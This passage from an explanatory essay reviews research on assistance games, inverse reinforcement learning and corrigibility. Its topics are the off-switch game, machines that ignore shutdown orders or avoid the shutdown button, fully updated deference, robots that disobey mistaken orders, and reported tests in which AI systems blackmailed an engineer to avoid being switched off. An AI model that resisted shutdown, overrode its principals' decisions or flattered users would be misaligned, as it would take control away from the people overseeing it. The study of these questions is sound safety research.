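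The theorem also describes the best the two could do if they agreed on their policies before the person saw θ. Real people and robots haven't made such agreements, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that programming a person to follow one is clearly infeasible. They leave open how two independent players would reach compatible policies.

### Paperclips and staples

In their main example, a person makes some office supplies while a robot watches, and then the robot makes some by itself. Each paperclip is worth θ and each staple 1 − θ, where θ is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The person can make two items in any combination. The robot can make 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each.

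Suppose the robot assumes, as IRL usually does, that the person makes whatever is worth most at that moment. If it sees two staples, it concludes that θ is between 0 and 0.5, with an average of 0.25. Since it will get no more evidence, it should act as though θ were 0.25, by an extension of Ramachandran and Amir's result about averaging. It makes 90 staples, which have an expected value of 67.5, rather than 50 of each, which are worth 50 whatever θ is. If it sees one of each, it concludes that θ is exactly 0.5 and makes 50 of each.

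Now suppose θ is 0.49, so the person very slightly prefers staples.

| The person makes | Worth | The robot then makes | Worth | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| two staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.9 | 46.92 |
| one of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50 | 51 |
| two paperclips | 0.98 | 90 paperclips | 44.1 | 45.08 |

Making one of each gives the person 0.02 less reward on their own move, but it gains them 4.1 on the robot's move because it better shows the robot what they want.

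To see when this is worthwhile, we can compare the totals for any θ. Making two staples gives 2(1 − θ) + 90(1 − θ) = 92(1 − θ), making two paperclips gives 92θ, and making one of each always gives 1 + 50 = 51. One of each is better than two staples when 92(1 − θ) < 51, which means θ > 41/92, and better than two paperclips when 92θ < 51, which means θ < 51/92. So the person should make one of each when θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly between 0.45 and 0.55.

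Knowing that the person is doing this doesn't change the robot's best response. If the person makes two staples, θ is below 41/92, and the robot should still make 90 staples. If the person makes one of each, θ is in the middle, with an average of 0.5, so making 50 of each is still best. The two policies are therefore best responses to each other.

The example proves that showing a robot expert behaviour is not always the best way to teach it, even if the robot expects expert behaviour. But the gain from teaching is small here. Averaged over all values of θ, the total rises from 69 to about 69.27. Even telling the robot θ outright would have added only 0.28 to the 69, because when the robot misjudged a preference in this game, the person was usually close to indifferent.

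Hadfield-Menell and colleagues then tried a larger problem on a grid. Each reward function was a weighted sum of 3 or 10 features, each centred on a different place. The robot knew where the centres were but not the weights. A simulated person steered for the first half of the game. The robot then started again from a random square and acted alone. An "expert" demonstrator went straight to the place with the highest reward and stayed there, so the robot learned little except where that place was. An "instructive" demonstrator also tried to match the mix of features the robot would expect from someone with the true weights. In the illustrated example, this demonstrator visited both high-reward areas.

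Across 500 randomly chosen sets of weights, the robot that learned from instructive demonstrations lost significantly less reward and estimated the weights more accurately. It did best when its model assumed the demonstrator was somewhat noisy. It learned nothing when the model assumed random behaviour, and when the model assumed perfect behaviour, too many reward functions predicted the same path. The simulated teacher was given the robot's algorithm, which a person teaching a real robot probably would not know.

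### Mistaking a walk for a lesson

If people teach, a robot should presumably interpret their actions as lessons. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) investigates what happens when the robot is wrong about whether a person is teaching. The paper calls a person literal if they just do the task, and pedagogic if they also choose actions to inform the robot. A literal robot assumes the person is literal, and a pedagogic robot assumes the person is pedagogic.

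In their example, a robot watches someone walk and has to work out whether walking on the grass is allowed. If it is, a literal person is equally likely to use the grass or the pavement, while a teacher always uses the grass to show that it is allowed. Suppose the robot starts with a 50% probability that the grass is allowed, then sees the person use the pavement. A literal robot lowers that probability to one third, while a pedagogic robot lowers it to zero because a teacher would have used the grass.

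To see what these inferences cost, suppose that crossing the grass is worth 4 to the robot's errand if it is allowed and −1 if it isn't, and that staying on the pavement is worth 0. The literal robot crosses in either case, since a one-third chance of gaining 4 outweighs a two-thirds chance of losing 1. The average results are:

| | Literal person | Pedagogic person |
|---|---|---|
| **Literal robot** | 1.5 | 1.5 |
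| **Pedagogic robot** | 1 | 2 |

Milli and Dragan prove that the four pairings always rank in the same order, apart from ties. A pedagogic robot with a pedagogic person does best, followed by a literal robot with a pedagogic person, a literal robot with a literal person, and a pedagogic robot with a literal person. Each comparison follows from the definitions. The pedagogic robot is the best partner for a pedagogic person, so it does at least as well with them as the literal robot does. The pedagogic person does at least as well with the literal robot as a literal person would. The literal robot is the best partner for a literal person, so the pedagogic robot can do no better with them.

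So mistaking ordinary behaviour for teaching is worse than the reverse. But the choice of which robot to build also depends on how many people teach. In the grass example, the pedagogic robot does better on average if more than half of them do.

Milli and Dragan tested the two robots on data from an earlier experiment with 60 people. The participants moved through a grid to a goal worth 10 points, over tiles of three colours. Each colour was either safe or carried a 2-point penalty, so there were eight possible reward functions. Some participants earned money only for their own points. Others also earned money for the points another person scored after watching them, and these participants tended to visit several safe colours and walk in loops over safe tiles.

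The pedagogic robot did worst with people who weren't trying to teach, as the theorem predicts. Surprisingly, it also did slightly worse than the literal robot with people who were trying to teach, although that difference could have been chance. With simulated teachers, the pedagogic robot did better than the literal one. Real teachers evidently differed from the model of them, even though it was a leading model in cognitive science and researchers had already tuned it to this experiment.

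One reason may be that many people asked to teach did not do so consistently. The pedagogic model was a better fit than the literal model for only 70% of them. When Milli and Dragan simulated a population with that mixture, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell by about ten percentage points, to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. But a fall of that size would still have left the pedagogic robot ahead, so there must have been other differences that nobody had identified.

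Mixing the two kinds of behaviour gave the pedagogic robot a model that predicted the teachers much better, but this did not help it infer their rewards. Milli and Dragan show how this can happen with an example, adapted here to the commute. Of three people who dislike the river, two always take the highway and one alternates between the roads. Of six who love it, four always take the river road and two alternate. In an exact model, a third of each group alternates, so an observer who thinks the groups are equally large learns nothing when someone alternates. With a less accurate model, in which two thirds of river lovers alternate, the same observer infers a two-thirds chance that such a driver loves the river, which happens to be correct, since two of the three people who alternate do. The exact model does worse here only because the observer is wrong about the relative sizes of the groups,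 and the other model's error happens to offset that mistake.

### People who don't know what they want

Even a patient and consistent teacher has to know what to teach. In *Learning “known” information when the information is not actually known*, Armstrong objects that CIRL assumes the person knows θ. He imagines an AI that asks someone what they really want. The person says money, and confirms it when asked if they are sure. Because the AI assumes that people know their own reward functions, it has nothing left to ask and starts maximising money.

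Armstrong thinks it is more accurate to say that a person has many partial pictures of the world, with clear preferences in each. "Money" is a good summary of what someone wants in ordinary circumstances, where money buys things and being rich doesn't make everyone hate you. An AI that understood this would describe situations in which the person had either money or the things that usually go with it, without the other. The questions and answers would help construct the person's "true" reward function.

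Suppose the AI starts with a 10% probability that money is all the person wants. If it estimates that someone who also wanted other things would answer "money" and confirm it only 1% of the time, the conversation raises that probability to 92%. If it estimates that such people would give this simplified answer half the time, the probability rises only to 18%, and it makes sense to keep asking.

So the disaster comes partly from what the AI assumes about people's answers, and a designer could change that assumption without abandoning the game. But the AI would then need a way to tell which answers are simplifications, and an account of what makes a constructed answer correct, which is harder to give when the preference has not formed yet. Armstrong accepts that assuming a known θ is harmless in many circumstances and can lead to useful systems, but he worries about systems that push the assumption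 to extremes. *Biased reward-learning in CIRL* makes the related criticism that CIRL assumes people are either perfectly rational or noisy in one particular way.

### Helping someone who is still finding out

Sometimes a person doesn't know what they like because they haven't tried it. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) studies this with a version of a classic problem about a gambler who faces several slot machines and doesn't know which pays best. In each round of this version, the person asks for a machine and the robot decides which one to play. The person sees how much it pays, but the robot can learn about the payments only through the person's requests.

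A robot can easily help someone who knows the best option but sometimes asks for another by mistake. If it always chooses the option the person has requested most often, it makes only a limited number of mistakes on average, however long the game lasts. The same rule can fail permanently when the person is still learning. Suppose the commuter has just moved to the city and tries a tunnel that is usually faster than the highway. The tunnel happens to be jammed that morning, so the commuter goes back to the highway and never asks for the tunnel again. A robot that assumes the commuter knows the best route will stay on the highway for good.

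A robot that knows the commuter is learning can take the tunnel a few more times to show them what it is normally like. Chan and colleagues prove that this works whenever the person most often requests the option that has done best so far. The robot keeps trying every option, but less and less often, and otherwise chooses the one requested most. In the long run, the share of bad choices falls to zero.

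They also found that people who learn badly by themselves can be easier to help. When each round either gives a reward or doesn't, one simple strategy is to ask for the same option again after a reward and a different one otherwise. Someone who does this alone never settles on the best option. But the robot can tell from each request whether the last round gave a reward, so it can work out the best strategy as if it had seen the rewards itself. In simulated games of 50 rounds with four options, this pair fell 3.5 short of the reward from always playing the best option, compared with 3.2 for the best unassisted strategy.

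For a robot to pick the best of N options for a person and be wrong at most a fraction f of the time, the person's requests must contain at least (1 − f) log₂N − 1 bits of information about which option is best. This holds however capable the robot is. For example, choosing among 16 roads with an error rate of 10% takes at least 2.6 bits.

The table shows how much the robot's help changed the total reward over 50 rounds for five simulated learners.

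| How the person chooses | Robot has the right model | Robot assumes the person already knows |
|---|---|---|
| Best option so far, with occasional random choices | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Same again after a win, switch after a loss | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| Each option as often as it seems likely to be best | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Options that might turn out to be very good | +2.43 | +1.28 |
| A nearly optimal strategy | −0.71 | −1.50 |

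In every row but one, a robot that treated the learner as someone who already knew was worse than no robot. Using the wrong model of learning could also do harm, and the learner in the top row benefited only when the robot had exactly the right model. The experiment included no real people, and Chan and colleagues call for research into how people actually learn.

*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* considers an observer who can watch a learner but not intervene. Someone who learns to choose perfectly may reveal only which option is best.

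The observer can learn more from someone who keeps making mistakes. Suppose a newcomer gradually learns how good each road is but keeps choosing with Boltzmann noise. If the observer knows β, it can estimate the rewards from how often the newcomer takes each road. Say the newcomer has v = 3 and β = 1, picks at random for the first 20 mornings, and then takes the river road 88% of the time. The observer's estimate of v will be about 2.4 after 100 mornings and 2.9 after 1,000, because the random mornings become a smaller share of the data. The proof's bound on the error shrinks in a similar way, but it is loose if the person rarely takes some of the roads.

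### Building houses in Minecraft

For years, researchers solved only tiny assistance games, typically with about ten possible goals or fewer. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, scaled them up to a game based on Minecraft, in which players build things out of blocks. Only the human has the plan of the house, which is one of more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible plans. Each block that either player correctly places or removes earns a point, and each wrong one loses a point.

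PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, mostly failed. Early in training, almost every block the assistant placed was wrong, so it learned to do very little. Laidlaw and colleagues got slightly better results by rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks, but they warn that such an assistant could earn more reward by stopping the human from building.

Their own method, AssistanceZero, separates estimating the human's plan from deciding what to do. It extends AlphaZero, which mastered Go and chess. At each step, a neural network uses everything that has happened so far to estimate which type of block belongs in each position and what the human will do next. The program then uses these estimates to simulate sequences of moves and pick a promising one. The estimated plan corresponds to the belief about θ in the original theorem. With the same simulated human, the best PPO assistant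 built 7% of the house and AssistanceZero built 27%. The number of blocks the human had to place or break fell from 200 to 158.

Training the assistant requires a simulated human, and Laidlaw and colleagues tried eight. Two pursued the goal almost optimally. They predicted real people's actions badly and finished about 96% of a house in five minutes, compared with 42% for real people. Others, which imitated recordings of five people, predicted actions well but built too slowly. Assistants trained with the nearly optimal simulated humans did worst. The best assistants were trained with a simulated human that used imitation to suggest likely moves and planning to choose among them.

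In the final test, 16 people each built a house four times: alone, with AssistanceZero, with an expert human helper, and with an assistant that had learned to imitate such a helper. On average, they rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 4.0 for the human expert and 1.7 for the imitator. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. The way it responded to corrections impressed participants. For example, if it built the walls too high and the person removed one block, it removed the rest of the row.

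The comparison with imitation is less decisive than these ratings suggest. The imitator trained on 10,000 simulated games before it learned from the expert, but the researchers had recorded only nine games with an expert helper. They did not test full RLHF, because people find it hard to judge a single move, such as a step to the left.

The participants also knew θ, because the experimenters had put the plan in front of them as a transparent blueprint. AssistanceZero therefore shows that a machine can handle an enormous number of possible goals when the person has one clearly in mind and the designers have described what all of them look like.

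Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training language models in a similar way. One model would play a person with a written task, and the assistant would talk to it without seeing the task. Another model would then judge the result against the task. The assistant would have a reason to ask questions, and less reason to make bad work look good, since fooling the simulated person would not fool the judge. For a programming task, the judge could use tests that the person can't see, so the assistant would have to look for bugs the person might miss. This would address the problem that Lang and colleagues found in RLHF, but someone would have to write tasks and tests that capture what people want.

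### What more conversation can and can't settle

Conversation removes some of the ambiguity in behaviour with little effort. A machine that can ask whether the commuter comes for the coffee or the view needn't wait for the café to close to find out. A robot that has never seen lava can ask about it before crossing, as long as it can tell that the ground ahead is unfamiliar.

Teaching does less for the commuter who wrongly believes that the highway takes 50 minutes. In a CIRL game, both players know the transition probabilities, so the game can't represent her mistake. If someone asks her to teach the machine, she will take the river road every morning, and the machine will become more confident that she loves the river. To help her, it would have to consider that she might be wrong about the roads. Both players also see the same state, which rules out cases like the stolen diamond, where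 the owner sees only a photograph.

However many questions a machine asks, it still needs assumptions about how people answer them. Christiano's lookup table included the person's reply to every question, and that didn't solve the problem. A machine that asks good questions can find the useful entries much faster. But it can't decide that "money" was a careless answer and "I come this way for the view" was a reliable one without assumptions about when people's answers can be trusted.

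## Does uncertainty about human preferences keep a machine open to correction?

A machine that has learned something false about the commuter does limited harm if the commuter can take back the wheel. Researchers call a machine corrigible if it lets people correct it or switch it off. A machine with a goal has a reason to resist, since it will usually achieve less of the goal once it is off. As Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Russell and his colleagues hoped that a machine unsure of what people want would let them switch it off, because a person who reaches for the switch probably knows something the machine doesn't.

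*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) tests this idea with a small game. A machine can take an action worth U to a person. The person knows U, but the machine has only a probability distribution over its possible values. The machine can act at once, which gives the person U, switch itself off, which gives 0, or defer by proposing the action and waiting. If it defers, the person either allows the action, for U, or switches the machine off, for 0.

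*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth 2025) illustrates the game with an example of Russell's. Rob, an AI assistant, is deciding whether to book Alice into an expensive hotel. He considers every value of the booking to her from −40 to 60 equally likely, so booking at once is worth 10 on average. If Rob asks first, Alice approves in the 60% of cases where she wants the hotel. Those bookings are worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 0.6 × 30, or 18. Asking is worth 8 more than booking at once because Alice can veto the bookings she doesn't want.

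The same reasoning works for any beliefs about U. If the person always decides correctly, deferring yields U when U is positive and 0 otherwise. This is never less than U or less than 0, so on average deferring is at least as good as acting at once or switching off. It is strictly better if the machine thinks U could be either positive or negative. If Rob were surer about the hotel, and considered every value from −10 to 90 equally likely, booking at once would be worth 40 on average and asking would be worth 40.5.

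Rob gains from asking only because Alice's veto depends on what the hotel is worth to her. If a power cut stopped 40% of bookings at random, waiting would be worth 0.6 × 10, or 6, and Rob would do better to book before the power failed.

### Mistaken answers and costly questions

Questions take up Alice's time, so Rob should ask about the first hotel only if the interruption lowers her utility by less than 8, and about the second only if the loss is less than 0.5. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) credits Rachel Freedman and Adam Gleave with showing that the original result holds only if answering is no burden on the person.

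People also sometimes give wrong answers. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, which should not give the toddler an off switch. Suppose Alice gives the wrong answer with probability ε, whether or not she would like the hotel. For the first hotel, asking is worth 0.6 × (1 − ε) × 30 − 0.4 × ε × 20, or 18 − 26ε. This is better than booking at once if ε is below about 31%.

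| Range of possible values | Book at once | Ask, if Alice is always right | Error rate at which asking stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| −40 to 60 | 10 | 18 | 31% |
| −10 to 90 | 40 | 40.5 | 1.2% |
| 0 to 100 | 50 | 50 | 0% |

The more confident Rob is, the fewer mistakes Alice can make before Rob stops asking her. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, show that five numbers settle the question for any beliefs and any pattern of mistakes: the probability that the action is good, its average value when it is good and when it is bad, and how often the person decides correctly in each case. Deferring is better than acting at once when

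P(bad) × average loss × chance of a correct veto > P(good) × average gain × chance of a mistaken veto.

If Alice approves every hotel out of politeness, both sides are zero and Rob gains nothing by asking. If she rejects every hotel she would dislike and, out of anxiety, half of those she would enjoy, then for the first hotel the left side is 8 and the right side is 9, so Rob should book without asking.

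Designers might try to keep a machine deferential by making it less sure about what people want than its evidence justifies. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this makes the machine less useful, especially when it has more actions to choose from. They also concluded that an overconfident machine will be hard to correct.

Even a person who never makes a mistake can lack information. Garber and colleagues imagine an assistant that has to delete files using code that works properly on only one version of the operating system. The user knows which version the computer has, and the assistant knows which version the code is for. All four combinations of computer version and code version are equally likely.

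| | Code for old version | Code for new version |
|---|---|---|
| **Computer has old version** | +3 | −5 |
| **Computer has new version** | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, the user's best policy is to approve only on the new version, which is worth 1 on average. The assistant can raise this to 1.75 by running the old code without asking and waiting only when it has the new code, because it then gains the +3 that the user would have vetoed. In this example, the problem would be solved if the assistant told the user which code it has. But Garber and colleagues prove that giving the person somewhat more information, or allowing limited communication, can make the best assistant defer less often.

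### Listening without obeying

The argument for deferring resembles the statistician I. J. Good's theorem that free information never makes a decision worse on average. Neth points out that deferring differs from getting information, because when Rob defers, Alice's answer determines what happens. Rob might prefer to hear her answer and then choose for itself.

Suppose Alice gives the wrong answer 2% of the time when Rob asks about the hotel worth between −10 and 90. If she says no, there is still a 16% chance that she would like it. A good stay is worth 45 on average and a bad one loses 5, so booking against her answer is worth about 2.8 on average. Rob will still let her answer, but it will book the hotel even if she says no.

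If Rob's initial probabilities are sensible, overruling Alice may well be the right decision. Neth objects that someone then has to make sure they are sensible. The off-switch game was attractive because it seemed to protect people from a machine whose designers had failed to describe human preferences correctly. But choosing the right initial probabilities over those preferences is presumably about as hard as describing them correctly.

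Neth also questions the theorem's assumption that the machine maximises average value and is certain it will update its beliefs by Bayes' rule. A machine that gives extra weight to the worst case may refuse free information because the information might mislead it. Exact Bayesian updating is also too slow for many large problems, so a real machine would have to approximate it. If a machine gives any probability to updating badly, it can sometimes do better by declining information. The guarantee therefore fails without these assumptions, but Neth's points don't establish how often machines would refuse to defer. Wrong answers are probably the more practical worry, since people often give them.

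### What an obedient machine gives up

A machine that obeys every order also carries out the mistaken ones. If the commuter who doesn't care about the river orders the river road on 27% of mornings, obeying scores 0.27 lower per trip on average than acting on what the commuter really wants. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) proves that a machine with a correct model of the person does at least as well on average by acting on what it has inferred as by following orders. Unless the person always gives the best order, the best such machine sometimes disobeys. As it learns, it comes to obey only the orders it would have chosen anyway.

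But the machine's model may leave out something the commuter cares about. Suppose the highway sometimes ices over, and the commuter orders the river road on those mornings. A machine whose model contains only driving time will treat these orders as mistakes and take the icy highway. In simulations by Milli and colleagues, machines whose models lacked relevant features obeyed less than they should have, and some did worse than a machine that always obeyed. Machines with extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than they needed to but still did better than the machine that always obeyed. Designers who are unsure whether a feature matters should therefore include it.

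Sometimes the machine can detect that its model leaves something out. Suppose a commuter can take a road of 20, 25 or 30 minutes and orders the 25-minute one. A machine that considers only driving time can't explain this, because someone who dislikes driving would take the shortest road and someone who enjoys it would take the longest. Milli and colleagues had their machine obey the first ten orders while checking whether its model could explain each one on its own. If the model failed too often, the machine obeyed every order from then on. This improved results when features were missing and made almost no difference when none were.

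The check relies on a machine that picks whatever preferences best fit the orders. Such a machine also acts the same when the value of β is wrong, because the error only rescales the rewards it infers. A wrong β can change the actions of a machine that weighs the orders against its initial beliefs, although that machine would do better if its model were right.

### Errors that orders cannot correct

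*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a machine that can learn everything it is supposed to learn and still ignore its off switch. The machine chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ. θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and only the person knows which it is. The risky action is worth 2 if θ is 0 and −50 if θ is 1. In one machine out of ten, a programmer has typed a plus sign instead of the minus, so the machine values the risky action at 2 or 54.

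The faulty machine treats orders as evidence about θ, but it prefers the risky action whichever value θ has, so no order can change what it does, including an order to shut down. There is a 5% chance that the machine is faulty and θ is 1, and the loss of 50 in that case lowers the average by 2.5. No outcome is worth more than 2, so the person loses on average whatever orders they give. The off-switch theorem doesn't apply because it assumes the machine has the right probabilities for what its actions are worth.

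If the programmers hard-wire the machine to obey a shutdown order, the person can order the safe action and shut down any machine that starts on the risky one. This raises the average to 0.9. But a faulty machine that can avoid the place where the button works will do so. Rewarding the machine for shutting down doesn't reliably solve this. If the reward is too high, even machines without a fault shut themselves down. If it exactly matches the machine's estimate of the reward for carrying on, any small benefit from avoiding the button, such as being able to use its parts for something else, is enough to make the machine avoid it.

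Carey also shows how a machine could pass the test that Milli and colleagues proposed. If it records a good action and a bad one under the same name because it can't tell them apart, it will predict the person's orders perfectly during the trial period and then carry out the bad action every time. Carey would prefer a small shutdown module, simple enough for engineers to verify, that worked even if the rest of the machine contained serious mistakes. The machine would also need a slight incentive to keep the module. Carey thinks this is feasible but doesn't provide a design.

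A machine can ignore correction even when nobody has made a programming error. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) consider a person and a robot who take turns adding blocks to a stack of two, with one block left for each. The goal is either an L shape, which needs one block on top and one at the side, or a second shape, which needs both at the side. The robot uses ordinary IRL and initially gives the second shape a probability of 20%.

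A person who wants the other shape will put their block at the side, but so will half of the people who want an L, since they can place the two blocks in either order. The robot therefore raises the probability of the other shape only to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.4), or one third, and completes the L by putting its block on top. If the person had put their block on top instead, the robot would have completed the L by putting its block at the side. Whenever the robot's initial probability for the L is above two thirds, no move by the person can stop it from completing the L, however rational it assumes the person to be.

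Lazarski and Fernández Fisac solve this by having the robot treat the person's move as a signal. Someone who wanted an L could have made that clear by putting the block on top, so the robot takes a block at the side to mean the other shape. They prove that one round of this reasoning gives the best possible result if every goal has its own signal and signalling carries no penalty for the person. They tested it on the block example, without human participants. In the earlier experiment with coloured tiles, people who were asked to teach often didn't signal in the way the robot's model predicted.

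### When the machine has nothing left to learn

In the off-switch game, the person's decision is the machine's only source of information about U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a machine with other sources might disable its switch, learn what it needs to know, and then decide for itself. Eliezer Yudkowsky has made this the basis of a general objection, known as the problem of fully updated deference.

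Suppose a machine assigns a probability of one half to each of two plans that people might want for their city. It would score 10 for carrying out the right plan and 0 for the wrong one. If people switched it off, they would carry out the right plan themselves, but less well, and score 6.

| What the machine does | Value by its own calculation | Real value if people want neither plan |
|---|---|---|
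| Carries out its best guess now | 5 | 0 |
| Lets people switch it off | 6 | 6 |
| Stays on, finds out which plan they want, then carries it out | 10 | 0 |

The machine's uncertainty would make it accept being switched off if it had only the first two options. But it calculates that the third option is better, and that option keeps it running. It can also predict that its uncertainty will eventually end, so it has a reason to protect itself from the start. If people want neither of its two plans, it will still question them carefully, choose one, and resist anyone who tries to stop it. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates this with a machine that asks which colour humanity likes best, then fills the universe with paperclips of that colour.

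In replies that Astral Codex Ten quotes, Russell treats staying on to observe people as an action like any other. If staying on might be harmful, for example because the machine uses scarce resources or is blocking a railway line, the machine should propose it and wait for permission. He also thinks the paperclip example misrepresents his proposal, because a machine could become certain of such a wrong goal only if its designers had given every better goal a probability of zero. He adds that if the goal it ended up with were only 0.1% off, people would still get at least 99.9% of what they could have had.

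Yudkowsky replies that the machine will stop asking, even if it is still uncertain, once it expects further evidence to be worth less than the effort of collecting it. He believes any learning rule people can currently write down would leave the machine far from human values at that point.

Russell's 99.9% is safe if it refers to how much value people end up with, but designers can't easily measure that in advance. A reward function could match people's preferences about almost everything but leave out one attribute, and a powerful system could then push that attribute as low as possible, as in the website example.

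Ivan Vendrov defends the uncertainty approach by questioning whether the machine is wrong to refuse to be switched off. If people want one of the two plans, and the machine will find out which, then switching it off leaves them worse off by 4. He thinks the example seems alarming only because the machine gave people's true wishes zero probability, so the problem lies in its initial probabilities and has little to do with deference. He concedes that a machine that considers every possible set of values might be impossible to build, and that developers may select machines for effectiveness rather than accurate beliefs.

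However, giving people's true wishes some initial probability isn't enough, because the evidence also has to favour them over the alternatives, and some wrong accounts of a person predict exactly the same behaviour as the right one. Paul Christiano's view leads to the same difficulty. He considers fully updated deference a good argument that, in the long run, uncertainty doesn't remove the need for a learning procedure that reaches the right answer from unlimited data. Finding such a procedure is his easy goal inference problem, and many researchers wanted corrigible machines because they didn't expect anyone to solve it.

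Christiano sees some reasons for optimism. It may be a long time before a machine has learned everything it can. As he understands Russell's view, cognitive science might also improve the model of human error fast enough to keep up with the machines. Christiano also finds it plausible that narrow value learning could teach a machine that people want to be able to correct it. But he isn't convinced that uncertainty about rewards would be the main reason such a machine stayed open to correction.

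### Which doubts last

Whether a machine stays correctable after much learning depends on whether its model allows for the mistake people are trying to correct. The commuter in the earlier example doesn't care about the river but believes the highway takes 50 minutes. A machine has driven with her for 1,000 mornings, and she asked for the river road on 88% of them. Then she sees a sign with the true driving time and asks for the highway.

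If the machine assumes that she always knew the driving times, it is practically certain by now that she loves the river. It expects a river lover to ask for the highway on 12% of mornings, so it treats her request as a mistake and stays on the river road. If it started with equal probabilities for v = 0 and v = 3, she would have to ask for the highway on more than 450 mornings in a row before it took the highway, because her requests would have to outweigh all the data it has already collected.

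After the 1,000 mornings, a machine that allows for false beliefs is still unsure whether she loves the river or is wrong about the roads. Suppose it considers the two equally likely before she reads the sign, and knows that she believes the true time afterward. Her first request for the highway then raises the probability that she doesn't care about the river to 86%. She can correct this machine because its designers anticipated the kind of mistake she made.

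Some doubts remain no matter how much data the machine collects. It can't tell from Alice's answers whether she usually approves what is good for her, or wants the opposite of what she seems to want and usually chooses badly. A machine that considered the two equally likely would stay uncertain forever, but it wouldn't defer to her, because her veto would be no better than a coin toss as evidence about the hotel (an ε of 50% in the earlier formula). Asking her would then be worth 5, while booking at once would be worth 10. When no evidence can settle a doubt, the machine does best to act on the average of the possibilities, as it would with a fixed goal.

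So lasting uncertainty makes a machine defer only if a person's decision still reveals something about the case at hand. For example, Alice may know each time whether she wants a grand hotel, and a machine that can't predict this will have a reason to ask for as long as it makes bookings. But the machine also has to assume that she tends to veto what is bad for her, which her behaviour alone can't establish.

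A designer could build in the assumption that every veto is correct, but the machine would then let the toddler stop the car. Neth doubts that such a design would last, because a machine that can't consider that people's answers might be misleading would be bad at any task that requires an accurate picture of people, and companies would be unlikely to use it for important work.

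## Do language models already contain the human model that value learning needs?

The onlooker in the commuter example started with a map, a formula and two candidate values of v. A large language model starts with far more. If someone asks it why a person might take the slower of two roads to work, it can suggest the view, a café, a dangerous bend, or a mistaken belief about how bad the highway is. Nobody had to list these possibilities, because the model learned them in pretraining, when developers train a network to predict the next word across an enormous amount of human writing, and people often write about what they want.

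Some researchers think pretrained language models have solved much of the problem that IRL was meant to solve. The publication Transformer quotes Adrià Garriga-Alonso, formerly of the safety organisations FAR.AI and Redwood Research, as saying that a pretrained system "understands human values fairly innately now". In 2019, Russell, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun were still debating whether anyone would ever get AI to understand human values. Developers now rely on that understanding. Anthropic gives Claude a written set of principles, which would be useless if the model could not interpret "helpful" and "harmless".

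Text may also contain people's judgements about which actions were mistakes, which a log of drives doesn't. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that an observer can't distinguish preferences from mistakes using behaviour alone. Novels, advice columns and court judgments are full of people saying that someone acted out of habit, was deceived, or came to regret it. A model trained on them could learn how people usually distinguish the two. As with the answers in Christiano's lookup table, though, somebody would still have to decide which judgements to trust when they conflict.

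The commuter takes the river road because she believes the highway takes 50 minutes. Suppose she asks a language model to plan her drive. The model might predict that she would approve of the river road, represent the fact that her approval depends on a false belief, and act on that fact by telling her the true driving time. But a model could predict her approval perfectly without detecting the mistake. It could also detect the mistake and still recommend the river road because she will rate that answer higher.

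### Imitation humans

Russell is much more pessimistic about the same kind of training. In a November 2026 talk, reported in Hindustan Times' *AI that learns from humans is picking up our survival instinct*, he said that the field spent decades trying to build rational agents and then, around 2020, "started just imitating human beings". He calls the resulting systems "imitation humans" and expects them to end up with the same objectives as the people who produced their training data, who want to be rich, stay alive, find a spouse, win votes and gain power.

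In the original CIRL paper, the robot that learned from people to want coffee had the same fault, but it was easy to fix because IRL produces the reward function as a separate object, so an engineer can specify whose reward it is. Pretraining produces no separate reward function. A network that learns to continue the sentence "I need a coffee because" has to learn something about why people want coffee, and at the same time it learns to write like someone who wants one.

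Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has written that models inherit "a vast range of humanlike motivations" from pretraining. This claim supports Russell's view at least as well as the hopeful view Transformer cites it for, because a system acts on its motivations. Amodei puts the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25%.

Russell's evidence comes from tests in which a system has information that an engineer is about to switch it off. Systems have gone through the engineer's email, found that he was doing something he shouldn't, and blackmailed him. This shows that a system can act to keep itself running, but not that it got the tendency from imitating people. By Russell's argument about fetching the coffee, a machine with almost any goal has a reason to avoid being switched off. The system might also be continuing a familiar kind of story about an AI that faces shutdown.

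Researchers could try to distinguish these explanations by varying the goal. If a system resisted being switched off even when this would help complete its task, imitation would explain the resistance better than pursuit of the task. Researchers design many of these tests to bring out bad behaviour, so a single case of blackmail is weak evidence of how often it would happen in ordinary use.

### How well do language models predict people?

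*Centaur* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2024) is the most ambitious attempt to turn a language model into a model of human behaviour. It is Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model from Meta, trained further on Psych-101, a text collection of more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. It predicted the choices of people it had not been trained on better than existing cognitive models did. It also predicted choices well when the experiments were changed, for example with a new cover story or an extra option.

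Binz and colleagues presented Centaur as a step towards a unified theory of human cognition, but critics objected. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) raises concerns about treating matching behaviour as a sign that the model shares people's mental mechanisms. The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and his colleagues gave Centaur a test of short-term memory, and it recalled up to 256 digits, whereas people usually manage about seven. In a reaction-time test, they got it to respond in a millisecond. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) makes a similar complaint about LLMs more generally.

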